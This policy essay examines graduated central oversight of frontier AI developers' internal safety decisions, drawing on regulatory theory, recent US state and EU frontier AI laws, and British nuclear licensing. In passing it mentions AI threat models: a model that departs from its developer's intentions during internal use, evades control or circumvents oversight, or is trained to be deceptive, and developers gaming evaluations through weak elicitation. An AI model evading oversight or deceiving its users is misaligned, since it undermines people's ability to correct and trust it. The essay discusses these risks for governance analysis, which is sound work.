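# Graduated central oversight of AI developers' internal safety decisions

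## What graduated central oversight means and where the idea comes from

Graduated central oversight is a way of regulating a dangerous technology in which the company that builds it makes the safety decisions and a public authority governs how the company makes them. The authority sets principles and minimum rules and checks that the company follows them. It intervenes more as the company's performance worsens, and takes over a decision only in extreme cases. This arrangement is also called the central-local model, where "local" refers to the body closest to the facts, in this case the company. Nuclear power, banking, aviation and local government all have versions of it, but applying it to the companies that build the most capable AI systems is a much newer idea.

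### Frontier developers and their decisions

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which underlie products such as chatbots and coding assistants. There are few of them because the work is expensive. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) put the number in the United States at five to ten and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models by what they might do, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control, but acknowledged that this definition was too loose for a statute. Laws instead use criteria that officials can measure, namely computing power, spending or revenue.

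For each model, an AI developer makes a series of internal safety decisions: whether to train it, whether to let the company's own staff and systems use it, whether to release it and with what restrictions, and whether to halt it if something goes wrong. Each decision involves a judgement about how much risk to accept. A developer may set out its approach in a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses severe risks, the thresholds at which it acts and what it does when they are reached. Anderljung and colleagues wanted risk assessments to determine whether and how a company deploys a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

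Outsiders probably see less of a developer's decisions about using a model internally than of its other safety decisions. A developer might put a newly trained model to work writing software and helping to build the next model before offering it to any customer. The stakes can still be high. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model that departs from its developer's intentions while the developer uses it to create new models or monitor the company's cybersecurity. A fault in that model could then spread to much of what the company builds.

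Under pure self-regulation, the company decides whether to go ahead using its own framework, which it can rewrite at any time. Under direct government decision, an agency examines the model and grants or refuses permission. Under the central-local model, the company still decides, but the law requires it to test first by a written procedure, name the person who signs, and stay within certain fixed limits, and officials can read the record. If the company skips tests, the authority might demand notice before the next model goes into use. If it keeps skipping them, the authority might take that decision away from the company.

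### From company rulebooks to management-based regulation

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist Braithwaite (1982) proposed that each company write rules suited to its own circumstances and submit them to an agency for approval. He had helped interview more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, and he thought two other approaches had failed: detailed government rules, which were slow and costly and discouraged innovation, and trusting companies to police themselves. Under his proposal, the agency would hear comments from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. It could not approve rules below the legislature's minimum standards. The company would run its own compliance group, and government inspectors would mostly audit that group. Breaking the company's own rules would be an offence. If managers overruled the compliance group,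 its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability.

In the internal-use case, a developer would list the tests a model must pass before employees may use it. Once the agency approved the list, skipping a test would break the law, even if no other developer had the same list.

Braithwaite acknowledged that parts of his proposal were already in use. American coal companies wrote roof-control and ventilation plans for the Mine Safety and Health Administration to approve. Officials told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days, though an innovative plan could take thirty. He also thought some standards should not be negotiated between agency and firm; the permitted level of coal dust should be national, and a mine that could not meet it should close. He admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to the problem that companies would draft their rules to evade the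 spirit of the law. He could only reply that they also evade the spirit of rules that governments write.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) added the gradation ten years later. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the amount of government intervention should depend on how well an industry makes its private regulation work, and that delegation to firms should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional". Enforced self-regulation, which had been a complete scheme in 1982, became one step in a series, stricter than self-regulation and milder than direct command. They ranked an agency's possible responses in an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base, and held that an agency able to use the severe responses near the top would seldom need to. They also gave public interest groups a part in the process, to guard against an agency growing too close to the firms it oversees.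 They treated responsiveness as an attitude rather than a template, and held that the best strategy depends on context, regulatory culture and history. Anyone designing a scheme for AI developers can therefore use the book's logic but must work out the steps afresh.

Christine Parker looked at the same relationship from inside the company. In *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (2021), she summarises her argument that the state should regulate the firm's internal systems of responsibility, which she calls meta-regulation. It should also strengthen the insiders who bring public values into the business, such as environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance staff. A company commits itself to self-regulation, acquires the skills for it, and then builds it into its ordinary operations, and outside pressure matters at each stage. Her book *The Open Corporation* (2002)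 also proposed requiring companies to evaluate their self-regulation and report the results, so that agencies can judge whether it achieves anything. An AI developer would then have to report more than a new model's test results. It might report how often its safety staff had objected to using the model internally, and how managers responded. Parker also records a long-standing criticism of the whole tradition, that letting officials and companies negotiate what compliance means opens the way to corruption and capture.

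In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) added a theory of when such rules make sense. A regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. A rule that prescribes equipment governs action, and a cap on emissions governs results. Management-based regulation governs planning by requiring the firm to analyse its hazards and devise its own controls. One of their cases was food safety. American inspectors had long judged carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Rules issued in 1996 required meat and poultry firms to identify the points in their process where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when a reading passed the limit. Firms did not need advance approval, which Braithwaite's scheme would have required, but inspectors could later find a plan inadequate. Massachusetts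 required less in its law on toxic chemicals. Firms had to write plans for using smaller quantities but did not have to carry them out.

Coglianese and Lazer concluded that the approach suits industries where firms differ or change too much for a single technique to fit them all, and where the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome it cares about. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Training methods shift from year to year, and an official can learn little about how close a company came to a catastrophe from the fact that none occurred. Coglianese and Lazer still call the benefits potential, because firms will not carry out costly plans for the public's sake unless the regulator finds a way to make them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash were more doubtful, and thought the results unlikely to be reliable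 enough for such strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Why the firm decides, and why it does not decide alone

The main reason for leaving decisions with the firm is that it knows more than the agency. Braithwaite took his evidence largely from drug manufacture. At one Australian subsidiary, head office sent inspectors, usually three, for unannounced visits twice a year that lasted more than a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Company inspectors could also do things that officials legally could not. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them or simply write down 100 per cent. An agency ruling on the internal use of an AI model would face a similar or perhaps wider gap in knowledge. But even the developer may not know enough,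 because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, a model's capabilities may be indeterminate while training is still going on.

Braithwaite also argued that protection would come faster if companies wrote their own rules. When research reveals a new hazard, an agency that writes one rule for everybody must first work through the objections of every industry the rule would affect. Companies writing their own rules could all start at once, and the willing ones would have protection in place while the agency argued with the rest.

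Leaving the decision with the firm also keeps responsibility in one place. An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged a result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. An American executive admitted that when colleagues could not agree on a drug's safety, they sometimes referred the question to the Food and Drug Administration to avoid deciding. These remarks come from confidential interviews in one industry about forty years ago, so they don't show how common it was to shift responsibility this way. It is still plausible that AI developers would do the same, since a developer with a government permit for internal use can blame the regulator when the model misbehaves.

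However, Braithwaite himself concluded that companies may be more capable than government of regulating their business but are "not necessarily more willing". Competition is one reason they may be unwilling. He described marketing managers pressing quality controllers to pass an almost acceptable batch because large customers were threatening to switch suppliers. An AI developer racing a rival faces the same kind of pressure when its safety staff ask for two more weeks of tests before a model is used internally.

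The other cause is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. A food company that makes its customers ill will not stay in business long, as Coglianese and Lazer say, so private and public interests overlap, but only partly. A developer that waits bears all the losses from waiting, while strangers may bear most of the damage if it goes ahead. Rivals are not a dependable check either. Braithwaite describes how two competitors of the drug company Richardson-Merrell tested its product MER/29, found it dangerous, and told only Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, similarly concluded that self-regulation of AI is an important first step but is unlikely to protect the public sufficiently.

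### Why regulate the company

A law meant to govern how a company makes decisions has to apply to the company, but some prominent AI bills applied to models or to uses of AI. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered uses of AI in decisions about jobs, loans and services. Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue that the law should cover large developers instead.

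They object that model thresholds rely on training computation, which has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it reasons about a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below California's threshold. Computation is also hard to count, because someone must decide whether to include failed runs and the generation of synthetic training data. A threshold based directly on dangerous behaviour would create a worse problem, because a developer could avoid being covered by the law by not looking for such behaviour.

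Rules on use have different faults. Training can make a model deceptive, and the customer has little chance of detecting it. Such rules can also be absurdly broad. Under the Texas bill, as Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to complete an impact assessment.

The argument most relevant to internal safety decisions is that some risks do not come from any model's features. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent both. The danger of using a model in-house also depends on the company's security, its people, and the other models running alongside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but a drug already on sale rarely becomes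 more dangerous because of what its maker does later. American law therefore regulates many financial institutions as a whole, while it regulates drugs product by product.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. The duties could range from disclosure, through a mandatory risk protocol and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection like that at nuclear plants. They say that some kind of meaningful transparency seems warranted, but do not otherwise choose among these options.

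Ball and Ramakrishnan take up two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think oversight of the leading firms would still be necessary then, and admit that they have no very good answer for the other developers. Braithwaite had met a similar limit in 1982. The central-local model assumes an organisation large enough to supervise itself, and he accepted that firms too small to support an independent compliance group would need ordinary government inspection.

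### How the working parts connect

The internal-use case shows how the pieces depend on each other. It starts with standards, which include a principle that the developer must understand a model's risks before relying on it, a required process for identifying those risks, and a minimum rule, or floor, that no company policy may fall below. Someone inside the firm then has to apply these standards, such as a risk officer or safety committee with the power to tell the head of research to wait. The authority learns whether that happened partly from public disclosures and incident reports, and partly from supervision, in which officials examine the firm continuously and at their own discretion, with access to its staff and non-public records.

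The authority decides how far to step in based on what it learns. If a firm has missed a test but has a good explanation, the authority may give advice. If a testing procedure keeps failing, the authority issues a corrective order, a binding instruction to fix a named defect while the firm stays in charge of its operations. If a model already in use looks dangerous, the authority can issue an emergency halt, a temporary order for the firm itself to stop training, using or offering the model. The last resort is takeover, in which the authority or its appointee makes the decision about internal use, or in the gravest case runs the whole company, until the firm is fit to have its powers back.

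## Writing the standards: principles, required processes and fixed minimum rules

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants its engineers to start using it next week. The law could govern that decision through a principle, a required process or a fixed rule, and each would leave the developer a different amount of discretion.

A principle might say that no developer may use a model internally unless it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. The developer then decides almost everything: which harms to look for, how to measure them and, within reason, what "acceptable" means. Legislators can write such a principle without knowing which safeguards work, and it won't go out of date when training methods change. But checking compliance takes experts and time, because an official has to form her own view of how dangerous each model is, and the company can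 dispute her answer. A company that wants to game the principle will interpret it loosely, conclude that the risk is acceptable, write down some sensible-sounding reasons, and say afterwards that the judgement was fair at the time.

Under a required process, the developer would have to test the model for certain dangers, record the results and the safeguards, and have someone outside the development team review the record before anyone uses the model. Coglianese and Lazer described this approach as management-based regulation. Unless the law adds something else, the developer may go ahead whatever the tests show. An inspector can easily check that the documents exist. It is much harder to check whether they influenced anyone, because a company that decides first and does the paperwork afterwards can produce much the same file.

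A fixed rule might forbid internal use of a model until it has taken a named test and scored below a set figure. The developer decides only how to get the model to pass. Compliance is easy to check, because the official needs only the score and some assurance that the test took place. But companies optimise for the test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company's software recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while it lasted. An AI developer could get a misleading score without cheating so openly, because the score depends partly on elicitation, which means drawing out abilities the model doesn't readily show, for instance through better prompts, extra tools or further training. If the rule specifies the test but not how much elicitation is required, a developer whose testers give up early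 will get a reassuring score and be allowed to use the model.

A law can prescribe a process in great detail without setting any level of safety, and California, New York and Illinois have come close to doing that. Required processes therefore don't fit neatly between principles and fixed minimum rules on a scale from vague to precise.

### How specific a requirement should be, and who should specify it

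Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wanted to help policymakers choose between principles and rules one requirement at a time. They object to describing a whole regime as principle-based or rule-based, because the right level of detail differs between requirements and changes over time. It can change in either direction. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome. (The comparison has a limit, which Schuett and colleagues point out. Nuclear technology came out of the military, so the regulators at first knew more than the industry did, and that is certainly not true of AI.)

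Their method starts by setting an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. That limit depends on how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. For the fixed rule on internal use, nobody can yet describe with confidence how a model used in-house would cause a disaster, or say which test result would rule it out, and both facts count against naming a test and a score. Legal certainty counts in favour of naming them, though perhaps not strongly when the rule applies to a handful of companies with good lawyers. It is less clear whether the companies' interests count for or against a precise rule. A developer with much to gain from going ahead will interpret a vague duty to suit itself, which is a reason for a precise rule or for close supervision, but it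 will also look for loopholes in a precise rule.

The next step in the method is to decide whether the legislature, the regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, should fill in the detail. The choice depends on which body has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how slowly each body works, whose incentives are closest to the public's, and whether the delegating body can supervise the work and take it back. A standards committee that industry dominates and that meets in private would be a poor choice even if its members knew the most. A regulator can protect itself by keeping the power to decide whether following a voluntary standard counts as complying with the law.

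Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed before the AI Safety Summit of 2023. They call the method coarse and are quite unsure of the exact placings. Fairly specific requirements seemed possible for reporting information about models, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Such requirements also seemed possible for labels that identify AI-generated material, where other fields offer standards to adapt, and for channels through which outsiders can report ordinary software flaws. Requirements for flaws specific to AI models need looser wording, since it is often unclear how to fix such flaws and publishing them might help attackers. Security against theft fell in the middle of the range, because AI security is a young field but national security agencies could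 apply their extensive knowledge of spies and thieves, some of it classified.

Rules for the other five practices, which matter more for internal safety decisions, should stay abstract for now. These practices are the safety framework itself, model evaluations, research on risks, controls on misuse, and checks on training data. Experts disagree widely about which safeguards suit which dangerous capabilities, and companies hold much of the relevant information. The law might therefore require a developer to keep a safety framework and describe its purpose and main components, while the regulator concentrates on examining what each company writes. Schuett and colleagues would keep even voluntary standards for evaluations abstract, because the staff who built a model know best how to draw out its abilities. Standards bodies could set objectives for controls on misuse, such as a certain robustness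 against attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and leave the techniques to the developer.

Their overall advice is to begin mostly with high-level principles, have regulators and independent outsiders closely supervise how developers comply, and urgently build up the government's own expertise. Requirements would probably become more rule-like as good practice emerges. The supervision is essential. They suggest that before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and that some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices.

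Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions, and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them is disputed. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

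The case for relying on principles depends heavily on the claim that judging is easier than writing rules, and that claim is weaker than it looks. An examiner can often spot a bad plan without being able to write a good one. But if experts disagree about which safeguards are enough, an official who rejects a company's framework has no agreed standard to cite, and a company with billions at stake has a strong reason to challenge the decision in court. A principle with no minimum rules behind it may be hardest to enforce when enforcement matters, which is when the company and the regulator disagree.

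### What current laws require of a safety framework

The American states have adopted only part of this approach. They require each company to have a framework and mostly let it decide the contents, but do not include the principle that risks must be acceptably low.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model has given expert-level help with a weapon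 of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Several are relevant to the decision to use a model internally: how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that a model used in-house will circumvent oversight. But the statute does not set the thresholds or define adequate safeguards. A company could apparently comply with very high thresholds and modest safeguards, as long as its framework covered all ten subjects and it followed that framework.

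Like Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, this punishes companies for breaking their own rules, but it has neither official approval of those rules nor a legislated minimum. A company therefore breaks the law if it falls short of ambitious promises but complies if it keeps modest ones. The penalty is also small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even for the smallest company in the "large" category, that is no more than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for each violation.

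New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was an adequacy standard written as a principle. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that closely track California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

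The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer includes that prohibition in its framework duty. The duty repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, except that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That wording might let officials reject a vague framework, though probably not a weak one. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and could add requirements. It is uncertain whether the department could use that power to set a minimum level of safety, and a developer would probably challenge an attempt to do so.

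Illinois modelled SB 315, signed in July 2026, on the other two states' laws, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is an annual independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act encourages but does not require disclosures that match industry best practice. Carahsoft, a software distributor, summarises the penalties, which are the same as New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all of them. If so, the standard requires developers to have a framework and follow it.

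The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring that the framework be good enough. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, a duty defined by results. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a process for meeting that duty. A company that signs the code writes a framework, defines risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and commits to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if its risks meet those criteria. The company drafts the criteria itself, but it must send the framework to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, can enforce the statutory duty if the criteria are too lax. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it complies with the Act by other means.

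| Law | Who must have a framework | Duty begins | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, on the California model | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
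| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2025 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Commitments that a company can rewrite

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Schuett and colleagues list the contents of the early ones as thresholds, tests, planned safeguards and a commitment to pause developing and deploying a model if the company cannot put the safeguards in place. They give Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. The American state laws do not require a commitment to pause.

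In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor reported the same month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the public may be no safer, and the company loses influence over how the technology develops. But this also means that a public authority cannot rely on such a pledge, because competition made it hard to keep, and competition was a large part of why the public might have wanted it.

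SB 53 was already in force. It requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days with a justification, but no official has to agree that the new version is as safe as the old one. A possible fine of $1 million probably had little influence on a company of Anthropic's size. The law still creates a bad incentive, because a company that can be punished for breaking its own promises reduces its legal risk by deleting the demanding ones.

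A national minimum rule that applied to every frontier developer would remove some of the competitive pressure. If all of them had to stop when they could not put the required safeguards in place, no American developer would fall behind another by stopping. They could still fall behind developers abroad, so a national rule would weaken Anthropic's argument but not refute it.

### A floor that may only rise

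Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed minimum rules of this sort in August 2026 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation. The proposed law would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test is spending, it would cover a well-funded company with no revenue. California's law would treat that company as a smaller developer and not require it to have a framework. The proposed law would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

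Each developer would still write its own framework, but it would have to address five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation; and the autonomy of models, including loss of control. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, and which results would require it to respond. It would also have to state the conditions under which it would stop. A regulator would hold the framework to federal minimum standards. ARI distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework meets the minimum). Private verifiers might one day help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy.

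The regulator would set the minimum rules and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on developers' published commitments, technical analysis by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independent research, and what examiners had found inside the companies. Developers would have a say in the standards but would not write them. The regulator would consider what the industry has already shown to be feasible, but could require more than any developer yet does.

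ARI is not entirely clear about whether the floor can be lowered. Its summary says that standards never drop below a level already set, but its fuller explanation lets the regulator relax a technical standard if safety science has advanced and the public's margin of safety is no lower than in the previous cycle. The fuller version is more sensible, but it requires the regulator to compare safety margins. Suppose the floor requires two weeks of testing by human experts before a developer uses a model internally, and a new automated test takes one day. The regulator may accept the new test instead only if it can show that the margin has not shrunk. If nobody can measure the margin, a cautious official will keep the old test and add the new one.

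Rising minimum standards could therefore lock in rules based on weak science. Schuett and colleagues warned that specific rules about poorly understood risks can easily be ineffective or impose needless burdens, and these mistakes last longer when the rules are hard to withdraw. ARI's plan offers some protection. The whole law would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the regular reviews would at least force the regulator to look at old requirements. But the regulator could not remove any of the five risk areas, because they would be in the statute.

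Doing without written standards has drawbacks too. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers face limits they can neither read in advance nor easily contest, and even imperfect written minimum rules would be an improvement for them and the public. Written standards would also give officials a basis they can cite when they reject a framework. ARI also says that when a company and the regulator dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the company should halt until they have resolved it. That puts the burden of delay on the developer, and a slow or timid regulator could effectively veto the work by leaving the dispute unresolved.

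Minimum rules that tighten over time might also discourage companies from doing or publishing more than the law requires. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the Soviet factories that held back output because beating one year's quota meant a higher quota the next. ARI says that a developer which demonstrates stronger measures can prompt stricter requirements in the next cycle. A developer that discovers an expensive but effective test for internal models may therefore prefer not to mention it. Examiners with access to the company would make it harder to hide a test already in use, but the company could respond by not adopting such tests.

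But a developer that already uses the expensive test gains if its rivals must use it too, and might publish for that reason. Which motive is stronger probably depends on whether the company is ahead of its competitors on safety and expects to stay ahead. Minimum rules that tighten over time haven't been tried for AI, so experience can't yet settle the question.

Both objections are strongest against a minimum rule that names specific tests and scores. The rule could instead require that, before a developer uses a model internally, its testers try at least as hard to draw out the model's dangerous abilities as its engineers will try to draw out the useful ones. This requirement would still apply if the tests changed, and it would become more demanding as the company's methods improved, without the regulator having to write anyone's best practice into law. But someone would have to judge whether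 the testers had tried as hard as the engineers would, so checking compliance would be expensive, as it is for a principle.

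## Safety decisions inside the firm: who must decide, and how a regulator shapes that

Someone inside the company has to apply a safety standard long before an official can check the result. Suppose a developer's safety staff want two more weeks to test a new model, but the head of research wants engineers to start using it on Monday. The outcome depends on who has the authority to decide, how much that person knows about the tests, and whether employees can object without damaging their careers. A regulator can influence all three while leaving the decision to the company, by requiring it to create certain bodies and by controlling the terms on which they work.

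### The bodies a regulator can require

The simplest requirement is a named officer who answers for the decision. This officer receives the test results and the safety staff's recommendation, then signs to allow the model into use or refuses. The company cannot easily claim afterwards that nobody in particular decided. But the officer may have other duties that conflict with safety. Anyone who is also responsible for the schedule has a reason to hope that the tests go well. A possible example comes from Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reports that the company behind the station had turned its Safety and Regulation Director into a Safety and Schedule Assurance Director. ONR considered the resulting changes to the paperwork minor,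 and a title reveals little about how a job works.

A board safety committee receives reports from management and the safety staff and can overrule the chief executive, but its directors know only what people tell them. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, wrote that at OpenAI at the time, a preparedness team tested models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case up to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. The board therefore depended on people the chief executive had chosen to give it the information it would need to restrain him.

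A safety function with the power to block works closer to the model. It receives the full test record, and nobody may use the model until it agrees. British nuclear companies have a design authority, a group of engineers who review proposed changes to a plant and decide whether to authorise them. Managers in a hurry can often avoid such a group by describing a large change as a small one or splitting it into several.

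Internal auditors check whether the company follows its procedures and whether the procedures work, by examining records, systems and staff. They report to the board and make no decisions about particular models. They are little use if their findings arrive too late or if they audit controls they helped design.

The last safeguard is a protected reporting channel for an employee who believes that everyone else has failed. Whoever runs it receives the complaint and decides whether to investigate and whom to tell. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on catastrophic risks. The British nuclear licence requires a supervisor who sees a sign that an operation may be unsafe to tell the company immediately, and the company must record and investigate the matter. A duty to report doesn't protect anyone from retaliation. A channel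 that ends with the manager responsible for the problem is probably worse than none, because that manager learns who complained.

### How the British nuclear licence works

Nobody may operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must attach whatever conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", as 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* explains. The standard licence has 36 conditions. Many require the company to write and follow its own "adequate arrangements" for an activity such as training or maintenance.

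ONR judges the organisation before there is a plant to judge. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant can get a licence once it has shown that it has the organisation and arrangements to manage nuclear safety on a suitable site. The detailed safety report that justifies construction can come later. (The process may change, because the government is considering the recommendations of a taskforce that reported in November 2025.)

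The conditions give ONR six legal powers, which it calls primary powers. The last column of the table shows how an AI regulator might use each one.

| Power | Example from the nuclear licence | Possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company may not change an approved document without asking ONR | Approve the safety committee's terms of reference |
| Specification | ONR names a stage that the company may not pass without permission | Name first internal use of a highly capable model as such a stage |
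| Consent | ONR gives that permission | Allow the internal use |
| Direction | ONR orders the company to halt a change or shut down a plant | Order the company to stop using a model |
| Notification | ONR tells the company that it does not accept a committee member | Object to a proposed member |
| Agreement | ONR accepts a longer interval between inspections of equipment | Accept a longer interval between audits |

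ONR does not use all its powers at every site. Its *Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025) ended formal approval of the emergency plans at some low-hazard sites in favour of routine inspections and exercises.

As printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), Condition 13 requires the company to appoint a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. A meeting is valid only if five members attend, including an independent one. The company must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can have a member removed. When Sizewell C, another planned power station, set up its committee, ONR (2025) reviewed the proposed members' qualifications and experience before recommending approval.

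Although the committee is meant to restrain management, it can only advise. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* on the condition, published in March 2026, tells inspectors to check that the terms do not require the committee to approve anything. A committee that approved proposals would share responsibility for them, and managers could then hide behind its approval, as Braithwaite's drug executives hid behind the Food and Drug Administration. The committee may still advise the company to reject a safety submission as inadequate. It also considers staffing, outsourcing and the company's safety culture.

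ONR defines independence fairly strictly, excluding employees, directors, contractors and anyone else who benefits from the company beyond a committee member's fee. But the company chooses and pays the independent members, and the law requires only one.

Condition 22 covers changes to an existing plant, including changes to procedures and safety-related software. The company sorts proposed changes by their importance to safety, and ONR can require the company to stop between stages of a change and wait for consent. ONR's *LC22*, a guide for inspectors published in April 2026, describes four typical categories. Changes that could greatly increase the radiological risk usually need ONR's approval in advance. The company tells ONR about changes in the next category, and minor changes normally go ahead without ONR considering them. Inspectors also watch for companies that split a serious change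 into smaller ones to get a lower category.

The category depends on how bad the consequences could be if the company designed or carried out the change badly, normally assuming that no safety system works. An AI developer could classify a new model similarly, by asking what the model might do if its training to refuse dangerous requests failed and nobody was monitoring it. If the developer could count its safeguards when choosing the category, it could use them to avoid the review meant to check whether they work.

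Condition 31 also lets ONR direct a company to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site by a set time, and the company may not restart it without ONR's consent. Condition 36 requires the company to keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and to classify and justify any reorganisation that might affect safety, which ONR can halt. An AI developer under a similar condition could not dissolve its safety team, or move half of it to product work, without first assessing the effect on safety and perhaps submitting that assessment to the regulator.

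### One modification at Devonport

Devonport Royal Dockyard in Plymouth maintains the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. Its operator wanted to start maintaining Astute class submarines in a dry dock it had used for the older Trafalgar class. ONR's *Commencement of Astute Class Submarine Base Maintenance Periods in 15 Dock* (2025) follows the proposal through each stage.

The company refurbished the dock and its cranes, wrote a new safety case, and revised its operating instructions and training. In March 2024 the proposal went to the company's nuclear safety committee. The committee advised the company to endorse the safety case and gave no other formal advice. The company then asked ONR to agree to the work, under a procedure in its own arrangements for condition 22.

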